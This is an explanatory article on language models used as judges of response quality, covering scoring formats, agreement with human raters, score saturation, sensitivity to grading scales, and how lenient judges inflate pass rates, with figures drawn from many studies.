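# Language models as judges of response quality: do they reward competence or surface conformity?

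## How a language model grades an answer

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, prompted or trained to grade text. It takes in an answer, usually written by another language model, and returns a score or a verdict. People use LLM judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because good answers to an open question vary too much for a simple program to check them against an answer key.

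The method began as a way to compare chatbots but has spread well beyond that. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) lists current and proposed uses of LLM judges that include student assignments, scientific peer review, content moderation and hiring. Public leaderboards also rely on them. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes one where GPT-4 compares each chatbot's answers to 500 hard prompts with a fixed baseline model's answers. In product testing, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 of the AI-written medical summaries that Google shows with its search results. Developers also use judges' grades to train new models, which learn to produce whatever the judge rewards.

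Using a language model as a judge assumes that a high grade means a good answer. A grade could reflect competence, meaning whether the response is correct, complete and useful to the person who asked. It could also reflect surface conformity, meaning how closely the response matches an expected length, layout, tone and wording, regardless of its content.

### What the judge reads and what it returns

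The judge's input is one long text containing instructions, the user's original prompt, and one or two responses to grade. Sometimes it also contains a rubric (written criteria to apply) or a reference answer (a trusted answer for comparison).

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, published the full instructions they gave the judge. Their default prompt tells it to be impartial and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must write a short explanation and then give its verdict in a fixed format, so that a program can extract it. Small changes to such instructions can affect the verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared 25 judges' verdicts when the same request was worded differently, and agreement fell on all four tasks.

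A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every possible token. When the judge reaches the place where the score goes, it therefore has a whole distribution over scores. Most users keep only the likeliest one. The alternative is to take the average, weighting each score *k* by its probability:

$$\text{mean score} = \sum_k k \cdot P(k)$$

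Suppose a model assigns one answer a 40% chance of a 7, 35% of an 8 and 25% of a 9, and another answer a 60% chance of a 7, 30% of a 6 and 10% of a 5. Both answers score 7 if we take the most likely score, but their mean scores are 7.85 and 6.5.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared a judge's likeliest score with the mean of its score distribution. Across four judge models from 2024, the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored answers on a nine-point scale, the likeliest score produced ties in 17% of comparisons on one benchmark, and the mean favored the better answer in 72% of those ties. The same method works for yes/no verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability on "yes" tokens by the combined probability on "yes" and "no" tokens, and treats the verdict alone as that number reduced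 to one bit.

The evidence is mixed on whether letting the judge reason before it scores improves its grading. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning narrowed the distribution. They suspect that the model's initial uncertainty disappears once it follows one line of argument. When they used the mean, scoring without reasoning did better in 30 of 40 cases. Reasoning mostly helped when the judge had to name a winner outright. It also helps with arithmetic, as the next example shows.

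### One answer under several formats

Zheng and colleagues give a primary-school arithmetic problem in which Benjamin buys 5 science-fiction novels at $20 each, 3 history books at $30 each and 2 philosophy books at $45 each. The correct total is $280, but a chatbot answered $295.

**Pointwise scoring** shows the judge the question and this one answer, and asks for a grade, say from 1 to 10. The input doesn't mention $280, so the judge has to work out the sum correctly itself to grade properly. This format needs only one request per answer, but the grades have no fixed reference point. Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores may shift when the judge model changes and may miss small differences between answers. Scores can also bunch at the top of the scale until they no longer distinguish between answers, which is called saturation.

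In **pairwise comparison**, the judge sees the answer alongside a rival, in this case $295 alongside $115. GPT-4 picked $295, which is defensible because it is nearer to the correct answer, $280. But its explanation called $295 correct and "checked" it by writing $100 + $90 + $90 = $295. GPT-4 got $280 when given only the question, so the answers it was shown had misled it. Anyone who reads only the verdict would miss this error, because one answer can be better than the other even when both are wrong.

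The order of the answers matters in this format as well. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. The test was hard because the answers were sometimes nearly indistinguishable. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judgments, which already grows quickly as models are added. Comparing 10 models with each other takes 45 pairings, and comparing 100 takes 4,950. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline instead, as on the leaderboard with 500 prompts, needs only one pairing per model.

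**Reference-guided grading** adds a trusted answer to the input. If that answer is $280, the judge only has to compare $295 with it. Zheng and colleagues tried this on ten maths questions, showing the two answers to each in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first cut this to 6, and supplying a reference cut it to 3.

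The reference has to be right. In that experiment, GPT-4 wrote it before seeing the answers it was to grade. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) rechecked the 40 references GPT-4 had written for the maths and reasoning questions in the same benchmark, and found that 15 were wrong or unsound in their reasoning. If the reference says $295, a judge that follows it will mark the correct answer, $280, as a mistake. The practice of letting the judge write its own reference persists. The Arena-Hard judge, for example, starts by generating one, according to *JudgeBench* (2024).

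**Rubric checklists** break the grade into small decisions. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, is a prominent case, and *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out the arithmetic. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and the judge decides only whether the response meets it. The score is then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points of all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points available}}$$

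with anything below zero raised to zero. Take a rubric with criteria worth +10, +5 and +5 for useful advice and −6 for a dangerous claim. A response that gives the 10-point advice and one of the 5-point items, but also makes the dangerous claim, scores (10 + 5 − 6) / 20 = 0.45. The grading of Google's medical summaries worked this way, with 41,180 criteria and a separate request to GPT-4.1 for each.

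A checklist makes it much clearer what a grade is for, but the grade still depends on the judge. In *MeditronFO* (2026), two judges graded the same HealthBench answers from one model. One judge's score was 6.9 points above OpenAI's published score for that model, and the other's was 16.3 points above. On the hard questions, the gaps were 11.6 and 27.4 points. The comparison with OpenAI is imperfect because the team generated new answers, but the two judges graded identical text and still differed by 9.4 points overall. The wording of the criteria may explain part of the difference. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that terms like "appropriate coverage" have several reasonable meanings, and that a judge has to choose one to give a verdict.

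**Reward models** are judges that developers have trained to grade responses, typically using records of which response people preferred. The model takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a score, with no need for a written verdict. The response with the higher score is judged better. Developers mainly use reward models to train other models.

### Agreement with people

The case for trusting LLM judges goes back largely to the same 2023 paper. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects including writing, roleplay, reasoning, maths and coding. Six models answered the questions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compared the answers in pairs. So did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes.

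On the opening questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, compared with 81% between two human voters. With ties counted, those figures fall to 66% and 63%, where random verdicts would score 33%. Either way, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, which did a lot to make the method respectable.

Agreement varied widely around the average. It was about 70% when the two models were close in quality and approached 100% when one was far better. The six models included LLaMA-13B, which had not been tuned for conversation, so some of the comparisons were easy.

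The bigger problem is that the votes measured preference, and a person can prefer an answer because it is right or because it looks thorough and they didn't check it. Zheng and colleagues aimed to approximate human preference, and they acknowledge that their single score combines accuracy, relevance and creativity. Krumdick and colleagues note that several later benchmarks, including Arena-Hard, also validate their judges against preferences, which leaves open how well those judges detect errors.

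In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well programs could predict human votes from surface features alone, such as length, punctuation and formatting. The best predictor matched 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes, compared with 50% for random guessing. A judge could therefore earn a fair part of its agreement score by responding only to form. The voters may have been influenced by form themselves, or longer answers may have been better, and Chen and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations.

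In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared the judgements of 11 models with 20 sets of human judgements. On graded scales, every model's ratings tracked those of non-experts more closely than those of experts. They speculate that this is because non-experts and models both rely on surface features. They also warn that high agreement between people and model judges may come from shared biases.

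### A tidy wrong answer and a scruffy right one

"Quality" covers several things that usually travel together. Two invented answers to the bookshop question pull them apart.

> **Tidy:** To find the total, multiply the number of copies by the price of each title. The novels come to 5 × $20 = $100, the history books to 3 × $35 = $105, and the philosophy books to 2 × $45 = $90. Benjamin therefore spent $295.

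> **Scruffy:** ok so 100 for the scifi, history is 90 and the philosophy ones also 90, so hes paying 280 all together

The tidy answer is coherent because each step follows from the one before and the three amounts add up to $295. It is also polished, with full sentences and a clear layout. But it is wrong because it misreads one price, and a reader can discover that only by going back to the question. The scruffy answer has no polish and barely any structure, but its total is correct.

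Helpfulness is a separate quality. If Benjamin wants to know how much cash to bring, only the scruffy answer helps him. An answer that gave only "5 × 20 + 3 × 30 + 2 × 45 dollars" would be correct but not much help, because he would still have to work out the total.

Whether polish is merely a surface feature depends on what the grade is supposed to measure. Tone and layout are part of writing a good cover letter, for example, so a judge should reward them.

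In ordinary data, good answers are often also tidy, so a judge that responds to tidiness will look as if it can recognise good answers. Researchers can separate the two by varying either quality or tidiness while holding the other constant.

### The invariance test and the sensitivity test

An invariance test changes the surface of a response but not its content, so the verdict should not change. For example, correcting the spelling and punctuation of the scruffy answer should not affect its grade for correctness. A sensitivity test changes the content while keeping the surface the same. Changing only "280" to "295" in the scruffy answer, for instance, should lower the grade.

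*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this pair of tests from software testing and applied it to programs that label text as positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another in a tweet to an airline should not change the label, and adding "You are lame" should not make it more positive. Google's commercial product failed 20.8% of the place-name tests and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase.

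Chen and colleagues applied the idea to LLM judges and defined a measure for each half. *S* is the share of surface edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and *R* is the share of content edits that change it. A good judge must score high on both.

A judge that gives every answer 8 out of 10 gets a perfect score on the invariance test (*S* = 1), because no surface edit changes its verdict. No content edit changes it either, so *R* = 0. Evidence that a judge ignores length and formatting, however strong, therefore can't show that it notices mistakes. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit, even to a comma, has *R* = 1 and *S* = 0. Both judges are useless, but averaging *R* and *S* would give each of them 0.5, so the two numbers have to be kept separate.

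Chen and colleagues tested how well seven language model judges detect scientific claims that go further than their evidence. A content edit might change a claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin" to say that it improves performance in all basins. The test included only edits whose intended effect was confirmed by a majority of three human annotators. A judge can catch more content edits by reacting to tiny differences in its own scores, but it may then react to surface edits too, so the researchers set each judge's threshold to keep *S* at 0.90 or above. On average, the judges held steady under nearly all the surface edits (*S* = 0.945) but missed about two thirds of the content edits (*R* = 0.319). Deleted hedges, such as "may", were the hardest changes to detect, and the judges caught 21% of them.

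That is one narrow task, and the seven judges were mostly small, cheap models. The best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached *R* = 0.561. A stronger judge might do much better, and a wrong total in a sum is probably easier to spot than a missing "may".

Clean edits are also difficult to make. Chen and colleagues had planned to include padding among the surface edits, but their generator kept inserting phrases like "as is well known", which assert something new. Even after they filtered those phrases out, the annotators could not agree on whether the longer versions made the same claim, so the team dropped the length edits.

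*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, built at the RAND Corporation, that runs both tests on any judge. Of the four judges tested on four benchmarks, none was reliable on every benchmark. On a benchmark about dangerous requests, the judges gave the expected verdict on 72% to 83% of responses after layout changes, but on only 50% of responses rewritten to reverse the correct verdict. These figures are rough because each test had about ten items.

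A test of whether layout changes affect a language model's grades needs a baseline. On student essays graded from 1 to 6, the judges gave the expected grade only 35% of the time after one layout change, but they did so only 37.5% of the time on exact copies of the essays. Most of the misses therefore can't be attributed to the layout change.

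## Why grades pile up at the top of the scale

Many LLM judges use only a small part of the scale they are given, a pattern called score compression. Saturation is score compression at the top of the scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), for example, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded 2,284 answers from 0 to 5 and gave 79% of them a 5.

Even an accurate judge can give mostly top grades, because the answers may all be good or the rubric may be so lenient that almost any answer deserves full marks. Grades may also pile up because the judge fails to separate good answers from bad ones, either because it doesn't detect the difference or because the difference is lost when it gives the grade as a whole number.

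### Telling the causes apart

All three causes can produce the same grades, so telling them apart takes information beyond the grades. One way to get it is a sensitivity test, in which evaluators insert a mistake that the rubric plainly forbids into some top-scoring answers and have the judge grade them again. If the marks stay at the top, the judge is at fault. If they fall, the judge can detect at least that kind of mistake.

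Inserted mistakes may be cruder than the ones models make on their own, so it also helps to have experts rank the top-scored answers without seeing the grades. If the experts agree on an order, the answers differ in ways that the grades don't reflect. The experts can then grade the answers with the rubric themselves to see whether it allows different scores for those differences.

| Cause | Marks after inserting a forbidden mistake | Experts' ranking of top-scored answers | Experts' marks on the same rubric |
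|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are all good | Fall | No agreed order | Crowd at the top |
| The rubric asks too little | Fall, but only for mistakes the rubric covers | Agreed order | Crowd at the top |
| The judge doesn't separate them | Stay high | Agreed order | Spread out |

Real cases are messier than the table, because the causes can occur together and because experts may disagree about what makes an answer good.

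### When the rubric asks too little

*Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared three AI systems that write maths and science activities for schools. Each system ran on four underlying models, and an LLM judge graded the resulting 120 activities. Every activity got 3 out of 3 on two of the criteria, fit with the learning objective and opportunities for active learning.

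The top mark for the first of these criteria required only that the activity clearly match the objective and help students reach it. Each system had the objective in its prompt, so few activities were likely to miss it.

Twenty teachers reviewed 30 of the activities. In their written comments, they described one system's work as creative and ready for the classroom, and the other two systems' work as more basic or generic. But on the rubric, the same teachers gave the three systems average scores of 10.05, 9.55 and 9.05 out of 11, and most of the differences in the totals were too small to be statistically reliable. This suggests that the rubric didn't measure what the teachers cared about. However, their rubric scores agreed with each other no better than chance, so the teachers may not have shared a view of quality.

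The judge also applied a longer rubric with 17 criteria, but this didn't solve the problem. All 12 combinations of system and model again got identical marks on the four criteria that covered objectives and clarity. Most of the variation came from criteria about how much thinking an activity demands and how well it engages students.

Asking the judge to be stricter has a similar limit. *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a small study by Overton at the University of Idaho, had OpenAI's freely downloadable GPT-OSS-120B grade four models' explanations of whether a text was positive or negative in tone. Relevance averaged 5.00 out of 5 for all four models. When Overton told the judge to be "extremely harsh, but fair", the averages for coherence fell from between 4.84 and 4.89 to between 3.63 and 4.50. Relevance stayed at 5.00 for three models and slipped to 4.99 for the fourth, presumably because nearly all the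 explanations were relevant.

It's also unclear whether the harsher coherence marks were any better, because nobody checked them against human grades. The biggest drop, from 4.86 to 3.63, was in the marks GPT-OSS gave its own explanations, and Overton couldn't explain it.

### What a crowded scale hides

Suppose a judge gives 70% of answers a 10, 20% a 9 and 10% an 8. The chance that two random answers tie is

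$$0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.54$$

So the judge gives both responses the same grade in more than half of the pairs. Even if it ranked all the remaining pairs correctly, its accuracy would be only 73% with ties settled by a coin toss. A judge that used all ten grades equally often would tie on 10% of pairs.

This matters most when picking the best of several answers. With eight answers graded in the proportions above, at least two will almost certainly share the top mark.

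In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how often such ties happen. They used 5,000 prompts from a dataset for training chatbots, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. Twelve judge models graded every response separately, without a reference answer. On a scale from 1 to 10, the chosen responses often averaged above 8, and the rejected ones only slightly lower. Two of the most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 70B, gave the rejected responses between 7 and 8 on average.

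Random variation can easily exceed a gap that small. The team had each judge grade every response ten times, with some randomness in the output. Even the most consistent judges gave their own most common grade only 70% to 80% of the time.

Girrbach and colleagues also reported how often each judge scored the chosen response higher, with and without counting ties as correct. Subtracting one figure from the other gives the rate of ties. Here are two of the judges on both of the scales that the team tried:

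| Judge | Scale | Chosen scored higher | Tie | Rejected scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Doubling the number of available grades removed many ties for both judges. Llama's correct verdicts rose by 11 points and its wrong ones by 4, so it could tell apart some responses that it had graded equally on the five-point scale. InternLM's correct verdicts rose by about 17 points and its wrong ones by about 18, which is roughly what random guessing would produce.

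"Correct" here means agreeing with GPT-4's preferences, which have their own biases. A rejected response isn't necessarily bad, because it may have lost narrowly to a better one. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that the judges are generous because most responses look strong in isolation, but with this data it's hard to rule out that most of them actually were strong.

### High marks for wrong proofs

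Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, removed that doubt by using solutions they knew to be wrong. They collected research-level maths problems and nine AI-written solutions to each, four correct and five incorrect. Reviewers had checked both the final answer and the reasoning. The judge's prompt defined a 10 as a completely correct and rigorous solution, a 5 or 6 as one that lacked key arguments, and a 1 or 2 as one that was largely incorrect.

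The two Qwen3 judges gave grades that clustered near 10, most strongly in the case of the larger one, Qwen3-235B. Two GPT-OSS judges spread their grades across the scale. More than half of the solutions were wrong, so good solutions can't explain the cluster. The rubric can't explain it either, because the GPT-OSS judges had the same one.

GPT-OSS-120B is also the model that gave everything a 5 for relevance in Overton's test. Saturation therefore depends on the combination of judge, material and criterion, rather than on the judge alone.

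GPT-OSS-120B used the whole scale but ranked the solutions only slightly better than Qwen3-235B. Son and colleagues ran each judge 64 times on every solution, averaged the grades, and measured how often a correct solution outscored an incorrect one, counting ties as half. The result was 71.4% for GPT-OSS-120B and 69.5% for Qwen3-235B, where guessing would give 50%. Averaging many runs showed that the Qwen judge had some ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but a single grade near 10 would have hidden most of that ability.

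It was still not a good judge of these proofs. Even after averaging, 53% of the wrong solutions scored above the mean for their problem.

### The same answers on 13 scales

If a mark of 97 out of 100 measured quality, it shouldn't matter whether the judge had been grading from 0 to 5 or from 0 to 100. Kim and colleagues tested this. GPT-5-mini answered the questions in six benchmarks and then graded its own answers on 13 different scales. The prompt asked for a single number reflecting correctness, completeness and quality, and included a reference answer where one existed. Only the scale changed. The researchers then converted every grade to a common range:

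$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{grade} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}} \times 100$$

The table gives the means for three of the benchmarks. Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult open-ended prompts, IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and AIME is a maths competition.

| Scale | Arena-Hard | IFEval | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
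| −5 to 2 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 68.7 |
| −5 to 5 | 97.6 | 82.0 | 68.9 |
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 83.2 | 70.7 |
| 0 to 1 | 94.9 | 80.2 | 67.4 |
| −3.7 to 8.9 | 94.9 | 82.3 | 71.1 |
| 0 to 50 | 94.8 | 82.5 | 71.3 |
| −2.35 to 7.85 | 94.5 | 83.3 | 71.9 |
| 3 to 15 | 94.3 | 81.4 | 68.3 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 93.9 | 80.8 | 70.2 |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 81.4 | 69.7 |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 82.5 | 71.0 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 77.6 | 65.7 |
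| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 77.2 | 67.8 |

The Arena-Hard mean changes by almost 10 points depending on the grading scale, although the answers are identical. A scale from 0.74 to 1.48 is unlikely to be used in practice, but even changing from 0–5 to 0–10 lowers the mean by 4 points. Individual grades change more than the means. Across the 12 other scales, 14.2% of grades differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's grade on the 0–5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20.

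Part of the reason seems to be that the judge favours certain numbers. In a follow-up experiment with a scale from 6 to 7, GPT-5-mini gave 78% of the answers a 7, which converts to 100 on a 0–100 scale. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 7 was still the most common grade, given to 59% of the answers, even though it converts to only 80. The language of the instructions also affected the grades. On the 0.74–1.48 scale, the judge gave English answers the top mark 34% of the time when its instructions were in English, 14% when they were in Chinese and 39% when they were in Japanese.

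The 97.4 on Arena-Hard should also be read with caution because GPT-5-mini was grading its own answers. It may have favoured them, or missed mistakes that it was prone to make. In a further experiment, the same judge graded eight models on Arena-Hard from 0 to 5, and their averages ran from 96.4 for GPT-5-mini down to 91.1 for GPT-OSS-120B, 71.3 for GPT-4o-mini and 42.3 for the small Llama-3.1-8B. So this judge can use much of the scale on these prompts, and the crowding is specific to the strongest answers. An independent grader would be needed to settle whether those answers deserve their marks.

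The eight models ranked in the same order on all six scales the team tried in this experiment. Saturation does less harm when ranking models than when choosing between single answers, because an average over 500 prompts can separate two models that tie on most of them. But the order only holds if all the models are scored on the same scale. GPT-5-mini averaged 87.1 on the 0.3–0.7 scale, which would wrongly put it behind GPT-OSS-120B's 91.1 on the 0–5 scale. Anyone comparing normalised scores from two different papers could make this mistake.

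Kim and colleagues also compared 17 judges on GPT-5-mini's answers to science questions and AIME problems. The share of grades that moved by more than 10 points between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales ranged from 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus to 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Stronger models were usually steadier, but steadier judges were not always more accurate. Qwen3-8B's grades moved less often than GPT-5-mini's (15.7% against 22.7%), yet it was worse at scoring correct answers above incorrect ones.

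### Compression toward the middle

Judges aren't always generous. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) tested several models on a screening test for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a trained person scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The test set had 100 drawings at each score except 0, which had only 97 available.

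GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22 of the 100 drawings that humans scored 5, and gave 60 of them a 4. It gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings that humans scored 0, and gave most of the rest a 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score 92% of the time, so reporting only its overall agreement would have hidden the problem. The errors matter because patients with the lowest scores are the most likely to need help.

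Zhang and colleagues argue that the models avoid extreme marks even though they can recognise extreme cases. As evidence that GPT-5 can use the top mark, they point out that it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4. But this could equally mean that GPT-5 can't tell a 4 from a 5, since it gave the top mark to 26% of the 4s and 22% of the 5s. A judge that could tell them apart but avoided the top mark would still have given it more often to the better drawings. Their explanation fits the bottom of the scale better. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the true 0s but to only two of the true 1s, so it did distinguish between them, yet it still gave most of the true 0s a higher mark.

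Medical caution doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers removed all clinical language from the prompt, GPT-5 gave the top mark to even fewer of the best drawings (5%). It's unclear why grades cluster near the middle here and near the top with chatbot answers. The clock test involves images and an even mix of good and bad work, and either could matter.

### What the remedies can and can't repair

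An **expected score**, the average of the possible grades weighted by their probabilities, recovers information that the printed grade leaves out. For example, a judge might assign one answer a 45% chance of a 10, 50% of a 9 and 5% of an 8, and another answer 25%, 60% and 15%. Both get a printed 9, but their expected scores are 9.4 and 9.1.

Girrbach and colleagues compared expected scores with printed grades on several benchmarks of paired responses, where one response in each pair was better. For most judges, expected scores did as well or better, with gains of up to 5 percentage points in average accuracy. They didn't work for Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, because it didn't follow the prompt that asked for a bare number, or for Qwen3 14B, whose probabilities were a poor guide to quality. For such models, the team trained a small classifier on the judge's internal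 activations, which recovered some of the missing signal. They also tried asking judges whether a response was good and using the probability of "yes" as the score. Those probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, so they tracked graded human ratings worse.

Using the judge's full score distribution doesn't help when the judge is confidently wrong. If it puts 99% of its probability on a 10 for a false proof, the expected score will also be close to 10. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that letting the judge reason first tends to narrow the distribution, which leaves less information to recover. Averaging repeated runs is an alternative, but it takes a lot of compute. Qwen3-235B wrote about 12,000 tokens per run on the maths proofs, and Son and colleagues used 64 runs per solution. They found that eight runs came within 5% of the scale on average, or half a point out of 10. When grades pile up at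 the top, two answers may differ by no more than that.

In **pairwise comparison**, the judge picks the better of two answers, so it can rank answers that would each get a 10. The result doesn't show how good either answer is on its own, because the better one can still be wrong. If the two are equally good, forcing a choice only adds noise or favors whichever answer came first.

**Anchored scale points** describe in words what each grade means. They can make grades more consistent without spreading them out. Kim and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to give the highest mark to a perfect answer and the lowest to a completely incorrect one. Without these anchors, 64.8% of its grades for 500 maths problems on the 6.2–7.2 scale differed by more than 10 points from its grades on the 0–5 scale. The anchors cut that share to 3.2% by restoring the top marks, which 95% of the answers then received. On Arena-Hard,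 where it is harder to say what a perfect answer is, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. The Qwen judges in the maths study had detailed anchors, but their grades still clustered near 10.

One reason may be that judges respond partly to the number itself, not only to its description. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a second paper involving four of the same researchers, tested this by reversing the scale so that 1 meant excellent. A judge that followed the descriptions would give a different number but reach the same verdict. In 30 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the scale changed verdicts noticeably more often than repeating the same prompt did. Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, reached the same verdict on a summary 98% of the time when given the same prompt twice, but only 81% of the time when the scale was reversed.

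On benchmarks with a known better answer, averaging the normal and reversed grades improved accuracy in 17 of 21 cases, by at most about 3 points. Some of that gain may come from breaking ties, since the average of two whole-number grades can be a fraction.

Scored examples helped more than written descriptions in the clock test. With 30 sample drawings, five at each score, GPT-5 gave the top mark to 52% of the drawings that deserved it, up from 22%. At the bottom of the scale, the figure rose only from 35% to 41%.

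**Changing the number of points** can reduce ties but also lower agreement with human grades. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models grade the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, allowing fractions each time. The average human and model grades agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale, although the best scale varied between benchmarks. This is compatible with the finding that ten points produce fewer ties than five, because matching people's grades is a different goal from telling two answers apart. A judge could put every answer in the right order and still match people's grades badly by grading everything too high.

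Harder criteria are the right fix when the rubric is too easy to satisfy. For the school activities, one such criterion might be whether a teacher could use the worksheet without editing it, since teachers complained about having to make edits. Whoever writes the criteria has to know the subject well enough, and the judge has to be able to check them. The maths rubric already required rigorous proof, but the Qwen judges still gave wrong proofs high marks.

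## How a lenient judge inflates pass rates

Many LLM judges mark each answer correct or incorrect instead of giving a numerical score, and the evaluator reports the share that passed. This prevents scores from clustering at 9 and 10, but a lenient judge can still pass almost every answer, which makes a high pass rate weak evidence that the answers are good.

### From true accuracy to pass rate

A judge can fail a correct answer or pass an incorrect one, and many judges make one of these mistakes far more often than the other. We therefore measure a judge's accuracy separately on correct and incorrect answers. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the judge passes a correct answer, and $q_0$ the chance that it fails an incorrect one. A perfect judge has $q_1 = q_0 = 1$.

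Now take a system with true accuracy $\theta$. A share $\theta$ of its answers are correct, and the judge passes $q_1$ of those. The other $1 - \theta$ are incorrect, and the judge wrongly passes $1 - q_0$ of those. The expected pass rate is the sum:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

Suppose $q_1 = 0.96$ and $q_0 = 0.25$, so the judge passes 96% of good answers and 75% of bad ones. A system that is always wrong then gets a pass rate of 75%. A system that is right 60% of the time gets 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 87.6%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 93.9%. The 30-point gap in accuracy between the last two systems becomes a 6.3-point gap in pass rate.

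Rearranging the formula shows where the gap went:

$$p = (1 - q_0) + (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta$$

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that the measured difference in pass rate between two systems is the true difference multiplied by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, known as Youden's J. In this example J is 0.21. A judge that guesses at random has a J of 0 and gives every system the same pass rate.

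Even a lenient judge can underestimate a very good system, because the system gives few wrong answers for the judge to pass by mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the bias changes sign when the system's true accuracy is $\theta = (1 - q_0)/(2 - q_0 - q_1)$, which is 94.9% for the judge above.

### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

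The example's error rates are realistic. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 buggy Python programs by high-school students, then judged all of the feedback. Each judge saw the student's program, a corrected version and the test results, and had to list the student's mistakes before marking each comment valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, rejecting any comment that made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

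Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but typically caught under 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge. The prompt may have contributed to the leniency by attributing the feedback to a teaching assistant, although it also warned that the feedback might be invalid.

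A failure this large is easy to overlook because most of the feedback was good. The experts rejected only 453 of 5,973 comments, or 7.6%. On that mix, a judge with $q_1 = 0.96$ and $q_0 = 0.25$ is right 90.6% of the time, but a program that passed every comment would be right 92.4% of the time. If half of the comments had been invalid, the same judge's accuracy would fall to 60.5%.

Collot and colleagues therefore recommend balanced accuracy, the average of $q_1$ and $q_0$, which doesn't depend on the mix. They describe two judges that look for safety violations in a dataset where 8.3% of responses contain one. The judge with the lower ordinary accuracy, 85% against 90%, catches more of the violations, 76% against 57%. Its J is also higher, 0.61 against 0.49, so it preserves more of the real difference between two systems.

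The mix of good and bad feedback also affects which mistakes matter. In the programming study, the worst estimate by any single judge was 17.6 points too low. That judge passed 75.2% of the feedback from the model Qwen Coder Plus, while the experts had accepted 92.8%. When few comments are bad, a judge that rejects good ones can distort the estimate more than a judge that accepts bad ones.

### Lenient judges and strict ones

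Several later studies also find that judges lean towards accepting. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges on whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, wrongly accepted attempts outnumbered wrongly rejected ones three to one, or about two to one for the strongest judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were acceptances of wrong answers. These figures depend partly on how many wrong answers there were to accept, so $q_1$ and $q_0$ are more informative where we have them. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) gives an extreme case. When judging whether code reproduced a chart faithfully, the model LLaVA-Critic-R1 accepted 98.1% of the good reproductions and rejected only 9.4% of the bad ones.

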